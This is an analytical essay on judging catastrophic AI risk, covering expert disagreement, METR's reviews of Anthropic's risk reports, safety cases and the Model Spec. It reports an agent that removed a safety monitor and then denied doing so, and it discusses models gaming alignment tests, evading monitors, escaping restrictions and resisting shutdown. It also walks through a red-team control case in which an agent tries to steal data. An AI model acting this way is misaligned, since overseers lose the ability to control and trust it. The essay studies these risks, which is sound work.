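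In practice, Jeffrey's view also prevents the severity of a catastrophe from being counted twice. Suppose an assessor believes that p is 0.001 but reports 0.01 to be on the safe side. A minister who sets L at 100 has a threshold of 0.0099, and so holds back a system that the minister would have released had the assessor reported 0.001. The minister's choice of L already allowed for how terrible a catastrophe would be.

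### When the probability is a judgement

A hydrologist with a century of river records can do most of what Jeffrey asks. The records are enough to estimate the chance of an ordinary flood fairly well, and a colleague who cared twice as much about ruined houses would reach nearly the same estimate. There are no comparable records for AI catastrophe.

Theory may not fill the gap. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a formal model would need in order to test one common argument for extinction risk. The argument is a drastic version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It holds that virtually any goal we could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. The paper takes no position on whether this claim is true.

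Its method is easiest to see from an analogy. Alice points a rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for judging Bob's argument, however elegant it is. Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to extinction:

- The things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, can't be basic building blocks of the model. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" has assumed away the difficulty of specifying a goal.
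- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment, since the argument says it would take the world apart for resources.
- Some outcome in the model must represent the extinction of humanity.
- The AI must have a realistic way around restrictions. It might work through other agents, copy itself, tamper with whatever is restraining it, or do something its designers hadn't foreseen.

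The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and simple enough for a team of outstanding experts to work out the AI's best strategy and prove that it is the best. But each item on the list makes the model more complicated. The real world meets all the conditions except that nobody can solve it, and a toy problem that somebody can solve will usually lack one of the features that matter. Experiments are an alternative, but an informative one might require building the kind of AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

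They say "might" because they haven't proved that a model meeting all the conditions would be too complex, and they allow that researchers could split the question into smaller parts and study those separately. The hypothesis also assumes arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may never exist. Still, if they are right, it is little reassurance that simple models show no extinction, because such models would show none even if the risk were real. For the same reason, nobody should treat the argument for extinction as established.

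Experience with actual systems provides only limited evidence about the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on the tests.

So assessors use their judgement, and Rudner's answer to Jeffrey is stronger here than in toxicology. An assessor of AI must decide how far to trust a test that the model may have detected, and how much to add to the risk estimate for dangers that nobody has thought of. Sensible people can answer these questions differently, and the evidence to choose between their answers may not arrive in time. The assessor can also see which answers raise the estimate. Henschen can stop the regress at a count of liver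 slides, but it is hard to say where it would stop for AI.

Even so, the assessor doesn't necessarily have to consult their values. They could try to give the odds at which they would bet and ignore the consequences. Weather forecasters do something like this, and the next day's weather shows how accurate they were. With AI catastrophe, nobody can check whether an assessor who tried to keep values out succeeded. So the argument from inductive risk is stronger as a description of how people arrive at such figures than as a proof that they could never do otherwise.

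An assessor can still hedge when the probability is a judgement, but the hedged estimate will be less useful to some readers. Suppose the assessor says only that the risk lies between one in 20,000 and one in 200, which may be hard to dispute. This is enough for a reader who sets L at 100, because the whole range is below that reader's threshold of 0.0099. But a reader who sets L at 10,000 has a threshold of about 0.0001, which falls inside the range, so this reader cannot use the estimate to decide what to do. To help this reader, the assessor would have to narrow the range and accept a greater risk of error.

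Anthropic's August report doesn't follow Jeffrey's advice very closely either. It states its main claims about misalignment in words instead of numbers. For example, it calls severe and pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely", and Anthropic thinks that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader can't compare "very unlikely" with 0.0001. Anthropic also raised its overall rating to "low" although it thought the old rating probably still held, so it seems to have been deciding how cautious to be as well as reporting what it believed.

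### "Big bang, low bar"

If the required level of confidence depends on the stakes, people who warn of a disaster and people who dismiss it don't carry the same burden of proof. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes this point about AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. His principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The threshold formula reflects this, since D/(D + L) shrinks as L grows. Price wants the principle to have a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and suggests his title.

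Price borrows an illustration from Douglas. A hospital emergency room would rather admit many people with indigestion than send home one person having a heart attack. A criminal court makes the opposite choice and lets some guilty people go so that it convicts fewer innocent ones. Price's own example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather affected the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had predicted the problem and argued for hours against the launch. NASA officials were "appalled" at the recommendation, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

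Price criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks, and suggested that talk of all-powerful machines benefits technology firms. Price argues that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to be as sure as a dismissal requires, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley were among those raising the alarm. He calls this "little short of reckless", though he doesn't argue that they were wrong about AI.

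The asymmetry is real, since a reviewer who sets L at 10,000 must be 99.99% sure that no catastrophe will follow before declaring a system safe, and few people can claim to be that sure about a new technology. But the *Nature* editorial was about what deserves attention, and that decision has different consequences from the decision to release a system. The editorial argued that talk of doomsday drew attention away from harms already happening, so on that view a false alarm does significant harm. Price answers that regulators can and should deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. The principle also applies to disasters that could follow from holding back AI. If doing so would leave humanity unable to stop some future pandemic, then D is enormous there too, and a low bar for taking one danger seriously doesn't settle which danger is greater.

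A more awkward objection is *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to hurt an enormous number of people. You give this perhaps one chance in a trillion of being true. He then names a harm many trillions of times worse than losing a wallet, and by the formula you should hand it over. However low you set the probability, he can name a bigger number. A principle that demands less probability as the possible harm grows seems to let anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome forbid anything. In Price's version, the NASA official asks the engineers whether they want him never to launch.

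Price concedes that the objection is reasonable, and says any practical reply must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one such estimate from inside the industry.

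Price's reply answers anyone who dismisses the whole subject as a Pascal's mugging, because a one-in-ten chance of death, or even one in a thousand, is worth worrying about on any ordinary view of risk. But a mugger can claim a 10% chance too, and we ignore him because he has no evidence and no track record. Price's reply therefore depends mostly on expertise, and it is fair to ask how much expertise anyone has in predicting an event that has never happened. The researchers he cites do understand the machines, so their estimates deserve much more attention than those of a stranger in the street.

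### One report, two verdicts

In October 2026, outside reviewers working for METR examined the claim in Anthropic's August report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the claim was right. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

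An invented example shows how the same evidence can support both verdicts. Suppose that 80 out of 100 models carry a one-in-20,000 risk of catastrophe and the other 20 carry a one-in-200 risk. The company's tests pass all 80 of the safer models, but also 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. Since 80 of the 95 models that pass are safer, the best guess about any one of them is that its risk is low, and that guess has an 84% chance of being right. But there is still a 16% chance that the model is one of the dangerous ones, so passing the tests is far from ruling that out.

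Whether the 16% matters depends on the stakes. The average risk across the 95 models that passed is about 0.0008, and nearly all of it comes from the fifteen dangerous ones. Someone who sets L at 100 can release the model even if it is one of the fifteen, since a one-in-200 risk is below the threshold of 0.0099. If L is 10,000, the company must hold the model. The tests would have to catch all twenty dangerous models to justify a release, because missing even one would leave an average risk of about 0.00011, just over the threshold.

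Levi could accept a reviewer reaching both verdicts. "The risk is probably low" is a statement of belief, and METR could make it without deciding how bad a catastrophe would be. It is harder to call a report "adequate" without deciding that. A report that leaves a 16% doubt would be adequate if it were about belt buckles, where a mistake would do little harm.

METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), follows the same pattern. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research, which is supposed to give early warning. An early warning should come while the danger is still small, so it needs less evidence than a declaration of emergency. METR was harsher about the February version of the section, in which Anthropic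 had called the risk "very low". METR did not think that report adequately supported its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

The October reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. Such limits can disappear quickly. A month later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. An assessor who can no longer measure the limits of a model's abilities has lost the best evidence for the verdict of "low", even if the model is harmless.

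Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not make that correction. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust the investigators' judgement on hard questions. Rudner asked for something similar in 1953. He thought scientists would become more objective by stating precisely which value judgements they had made, and that those who refused to examine these judgements would go on making them haphazardly.

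## Do experts disagree about the facts or about values?

Published estimates of "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, cover almost the whole range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks, so ignorance of the technology can't easily explain the gap between their estimates.

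People who give different probabilities of doom may expect different things to happen. They may also mean different things by "doom", which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes can refer to extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Or they may have different standards of proof, so the same argument may convince one person but not another. Values can affect how people define doom. They can also affect how much evidence people require, since that can depend on how bad they think it would be to be wrong (a problem known as inductive risk). A survey that asks only for a number can't show which of these differences explains a disagreement.

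### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. GPT-4 was new at the time, so the experiment is now dated, but it remains an unusually thorough attempt to explain the disagreement.

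The Institute recruited 11 sceptics from its 2022 forecasting tournament. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had given good reasons. Nine were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, and two were specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the Institute expected to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Since the Institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups is larger than the gap between experts and forecasters in general. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

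Both groups forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants in both groups read, argued online and met on video calls, where they learned to summarise each other's views well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the gap between the groups.

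The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates. The question most likely to narrow the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it is no, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Both think "no" is more likely, and weighting the two results by their forecasts gives an expected gap of between 21 and 22 points. The best short-term question they could find would therefore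 be expected to remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

### Longer timescales and milder disasters

The groups agreed on some questions that might seem decisive. The median forecast in both groups was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

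Their estimates also came closer together when the question covered milder disasters and a longer period.

| Outcome caused by AI | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
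| The same, within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics' in the top row, but less than five times in the third. Most of that change comes from the definition, since the date is the same. In percentage points, though, the gap widens from 20 to 27, and it shrinks to 10 only when the period becomes a thousand years. Nobody can check a thousand-year forecast, and several participants said they had little trust in their own. Still, a "sceptic" in this study could think there was a 30% chance of a terrible outcome, with most of that risk coming after 2100.

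Two panels from 2026 show how much the meaning of "catastrophe" can matter. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a similar question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

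These results are far apart, but the two studies define catastrophe differently. LEAP counts only events that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The other study's threshold, according to the university's announcement (University of Queensland, 2026), is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A series of frauds could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. The panels also had different members, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference in results.

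LEAP's own forecasts show the same effect. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, so superforecasters aren't always the more optimistic group.

Even when experts use the same definition of catastrophe, their estimates depend heavily on how fast they expect the technology to progress. The median LEAP expert put the chance of the deadlier catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Panellists also made different political forecasts, disagreeing about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

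### What counts as evidence?

Participants in the 2023 experiment considered a scenario in which, by 2030, researchers have a theoretical solution to alignment and most people who have thought about it carefully agree that it should work. The median participant in each group gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Part of the reason may be that the concerned participants were to choose the judges. But Rosenberg and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

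The groups also started from different precedents. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that when humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Both precedents are real, and the groups disagree about which one AI resembles.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to show how the same evidence can yield two probabilities. You know that one face has a star on it and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is 1/6 if you count only the face you are sure of, and 4/6 if you count every face that could have one. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance of this kind and recommends methods that keep the two figures separate. Someone who demands proof of danger will tend towards the lower figure, and someone who demands proof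 of safety towards the higher one.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offers another explanation, that many AI experts don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

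Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. The term refers to Bostrom's point that agents with different goals may pursue the same means. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

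Unfamiliarity probably explains less than Field suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of that correlation may arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Field also had respondents read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article, and found that the warnings had no significant effect on their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 experiment took part for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their views either.

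The sample has problems too. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

### How have the forecasts fared?

If one side had predicted AI progress much better, that might be a reason to trust its view of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 forecasts with events on the 38 questions that already had answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

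That counts against the superforecasters on AI. But across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with estimates of long-term risk. Someone can expect powerful AI soon and still expect it to be easy to control.

Experts have also struggled to keep up with AI progress in more recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

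These surprises all point in the same direction. They are a reason to take LEAP's 10% estimate for a world of rapid progress more seriously than its 2% estimate for a slow one, but they don't show that 10% is right.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four main ways humanity could survive AI, whereas most arguments about doom focus on how AI could destroy us. The paper treats these four ways as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails. One of its imaginary forecasters, the "alignment fan", puts most hope in the third layer, alignment.

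| Survival story | What saves humanity | Kind of step | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Technical | 0.9 |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Political | 0.8 |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us | Mainly technical | 0.5 |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems | Technical and political | 0.6 |

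The probability of destruction is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

or 21.6%. Each number is the chance that a layer fails *given that the earlier ones have failed*. This matters because failures can go together. If alignment fails because a system is good at hiding its aims, oversight is more likely to fail as well.

The classification in the third column is approximate. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban would be hard to achieve because developers are in a race, and each can hope to collect the rewards while everyone shares the danger. The same race affects the last two rows. They argue that a company that built a safe system would be tempted to make the next one more powerful and a little less controllable. A forecaster who knew everything about machine learning would still have to predict how companies and governments behave. If greater hope about politics led the alignment fan to raise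 the chance of a ban from 20% to 60%, their probability of destruction would halve to 10.8%, even if their technical estimates stayed the same.

Small disagreements about each layer also multiply into large ones about the overall risk. An optimist who gives each of the four layers a 90% chance of working gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, while a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely, but that is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. The chances of survival, 99.99% and about 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

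Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival partly to shift the burden of proof. Anyone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%, and they think few people can justify such confidence. But a sceptic can reverse the method by listing everything that has to go wrong and multiplying those chances until the product is tiny. The first method overstates the risk if its list omits a way to survive, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge theirs may, and the second understates the risk if it omits a way to die.

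The 21.6% estimate isn't comparable with the sceptics' 0.12%. It covers a few thousand years instead of the period to 2100, and its definition of "destruction" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy, so a sceptic from the 2023 experiment might accept the whole calculation.

### Where values come in

Rosenberg and colleagues specified the event and the date and didn't ask how bad it would be. The gap between the forecasts of 0.12% and 20% therefore mostly reflects disagreement about what will happen and which arguments are good evidence for it. They can't fully separate these two disagreements, because a person who distrusts long arguments will also make different forecasts. They also can't rule out that hopes or loyalties influenced the forecasts.

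People can disagree greatly about the odds of a catastrophe and still agree on what to do. The researchers didn't systematically measure what risks people would accept, but some participants volunteered a view. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response, because both were "too damn high".

Field came closer to asking about values by asking when we should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. People who answered "soon" agreed more strongly that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI than people who answered "never", averaging 3.4 versus 1.8 on a five-point scale. Beliefs about control may shape what people want, or people who want the technology may find it easier to believe they can turn it off. We can't determine which from a single survey. Field's survey statements also mix facts with values. 43% of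 respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about the probability of AI risks and about responsibility for them. The panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. Because these are totals for the whole panel, they can't show whether the experts who hold developers most responsible also expect the most harm.

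To separate facts from values, researchers would have to ask the same people how likely a precisely defined event is and the highest probability of it they would tolerate. The second answer may matter more than the first. If a single decision to release a system carried the whole risk, the threshold formula would give a different cutoff for each group's final estimate. At 20%, a reviewer should hold the system back if a catastrophe would be more than 4 times as bad as a needless delay. At 0.12%, the catastrophe would have to be more than about 832 times as bad. A reviewer who thinks human extinction would be a thousand times as bad as a needless delay should therefore hold the system back on either estimate.

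## What does the engineering view explain, and what does it leave out?

An engineer would consider a system safe to release if there were good evidence that people could control it. On this view, control comes before politics and any choice of goals, because people can't make a system serve anyone's values if they can't steer it.

Suppose a democratic assembly and a dictator each have a copy of the same powerful machine, and neither can make it do what they ask. If the machine would destroy humanity in pursuit of some accidental goal, it would do so for both, even if the assembly had spent years debating what to ask for and the dictator had thought only of himself. Who gives the orders starts to matter once somebody has worked out how to make the machine follow them.

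The argument assumes that somebody will switch the machine on. The assembly could instead leave it off without solving any engineering problem. Control is the first problem to solve only if people will build such machines anyway, or want the benefits enough to try.

### From Friendly AI to safety cases

Yudkowsky described the problem early on as one of engineering, though he never thought it was only that. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he separated technical failure, in which a machine doesn't work as its makers expected, from philosophical failure, in which they set out to build the wrong thing. He called the border between them thin, since working out what to ask for can take deep technical understanding. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* named the technical side the "control problem" and divided the possible solutions into limiting what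 a machine can do and shaping its goals.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought AI safety into ordinary machine learning by considering what could go wrong with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it would take longer. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It can't ask a human about every object it might throw away, it shouldn't experiment with a wet mop on an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Researchers could study all these problems with the systems they already had, without taking a view on superintelligence. The paper defined accidents by reference to what the designer intended, so it didn't consider whether the designer's aim was good.

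As models improved, companies began to test them directly for dangerous abilities, such as evading a monitor. Somebody still has to work out what a score of 22% on a covert task implies about safety. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports serve a similar purpose for AI, but are less formal.

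*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer might make: that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it wouldn't cause one even if it could, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The paper predicts that developers will move down this list as systems become more powerful. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 rested mainly on the first argument, which will be the first to fail as AI improves.

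### Inside a safety case

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a company wants to use an AI agent internally and must show that the agent won't smuggle out sensitive data. Before deployment, a red team (people who play the attacker) makes the agent try to steal data in a simulated workplace with the company's safeguards switched on. The table follows the case from claim to argument to evidence, and the last column marks where the case needs a normative premise.

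| Part of the case | In this example | Value judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is unlikely enough to do unacceptable harm by stealing data | Which harms are unacceptable, and how unlikely is enough |
| Argument: ability | The red team brought out the agent's full ability to steal | How long to search for hidden ability before stopping |
| Argument: setting | The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test | Little, if the company can measure this |
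| Argument: forecast | The prediction from test to real use errs on the side of caution | How much caution |
| Evidence | The red team's success rate | Which error to guard against when a result is doubtful |

If the red team makes 300 attempts and fails every time, the true success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of 1%, 300 straight failures would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A company that tolerates a 5% chance of such a run can report that the rate is below 1%, while one that tolerates only a 1% chance must report a limit of about 1.5% from the same evidence. Neither figure is enough to determine whether the agent is safe to use, because that depends on what it could steal, and losing the design of a pathogen is much more dangerous than losing a customer list.

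Engineers can fairly reply that all this is also true of bridges, and that it doesn't make the strength of steel a political matter. A good safety case also makes its value judgements easier for other people to find and challenge.

### A technical diagnosis with a political remedy

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that nobody is close to being able to write an honest safety case for superintelligence. Engineers build a modern AI by running a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well in training. They don't design its behaviour line by line, and they can't read its goals from the numbers. Training may also produce goals that nobody wanted. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but humans came to like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no calories. A system that learns to please people in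 training might likewise end up with a goal that only resembles pleasing people. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from one that killed everyone.

Many researchers at AI companies reject that last step. They expect abilities to grow gradually enough that they can learn how to control stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these lessons may not apply to stronger systems, because a system too weak to escape provides little evidence about what it would do if it could. This is a very important factual dispute, but the evidence that would settle it might come too late to be useful.

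They want an international treaty to halt the work, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips and, as a last resort, military force against a data centre used to break the ban. The two are among the people most convinced that the problem is technical, but they want politicians to act first because a halt could limit the danger while there is no technical solution.

The case for the treaty needs premises that no experiment can supply. Its supporters have to judge that the reduction in risk is worth the medicines and wealth that a halt would delay, and that some states are justified in using force against others to achieve it. Few people would find these judgments hard if death were as certain as the book's title implies, but they are harder at the much lower probabilities that many experts give.

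### Can engineers solve their part first?

The control-first argument suggests that engineers should first learn how to install goals, and everyone else should then decide which goals to install. Iason Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, challenges this order in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that technical and normative choices constrain each other, because some methods make certain values easier to install, and the values people want affect which methods are suitable.

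His example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This fits moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism, more easily than theories based on rights. Suppose designers give a sales agent 1 point for each sale and take away 100 points for each lie. The agent will lie whenever a lie brings in more than 100 sales. A penalty of a million points makes lying rarer, but the agent will still lie for enough sales. Designers whose moral view forbids lying outright have a different technical problem, because they have to remove lies from the agent's options, and for that they need a reliable way to recognise a lie.

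Companies train chatbots with a version of the method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a statistical model gives each answer a score. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When 60% of raters prefer answer A, its score is higher than the other answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot then learns to give high-scoring answers. If the company trains it long enough, it gives answer A every time, even to people who agree with the other 40%. The company has adopted majority rule among its raters, perhaps without anyone deciding to. It could train a separate score for each group of users instead, but then it would have to choose the groups.

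Some technical questions can still be answered before the moral ones. A reliable off switch, or a tool that detects when a model is hiding its aims, would help whoever runs the model, whatever they value. Technical and moral questions are harder to separate when "control" means more than being able to stop the machine. Gabriel distinguishes between an AI that does what a person instructs, what they meant, what they would prefer if they were better informed, what is good for them, and what is morally right. An engineer who wants a machine to "do what we want" has to choose among these before she can tell whether she has succeeded.

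### OpenAI's rules for GPT

OpenAI makes this choice in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It calls faithfulness the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

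Few people would object to any of the five, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that they often conflict. If a user tells the model to sell all their shares and put the money into a friend's restaurant, respect for the user's agency favours doing it, while care for the user favours resisting. Under the Spec, the model may mention consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect. It may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made, because that risks "paternalism or worse". OpenAI has put the user's freedom ahead of their welfare. A company with the opposite priority could build a model that refused, and engineers might find the two models equally easy to control.

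The Spec also sets out whose intent counts. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits that remain. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, the problem of the broken vase, from the top level of this hierarchy to one that users can override, although the change may make little practical difference. He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether rules or character should come first.

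Who writes the rules is also a political choice. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI connects the Spec to its belief that the control of AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet it writes the top-level rules itself. It has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance, but it decides what to do with the answers.

An engineer could cite the same document in favour of putting control first, because five well-chosen values are of limited use if the agent doesn't act on them. The Spec requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, but OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

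### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt the reasoning that made control seem urgent. They reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They find that the first premise requires "general" intelligence, while the second requires only "instrumental" intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end.

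General intelligence, as humans have it, includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine with that ability might give up a goal like making paperclips, and a machine without it might be too limited to escape our control. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

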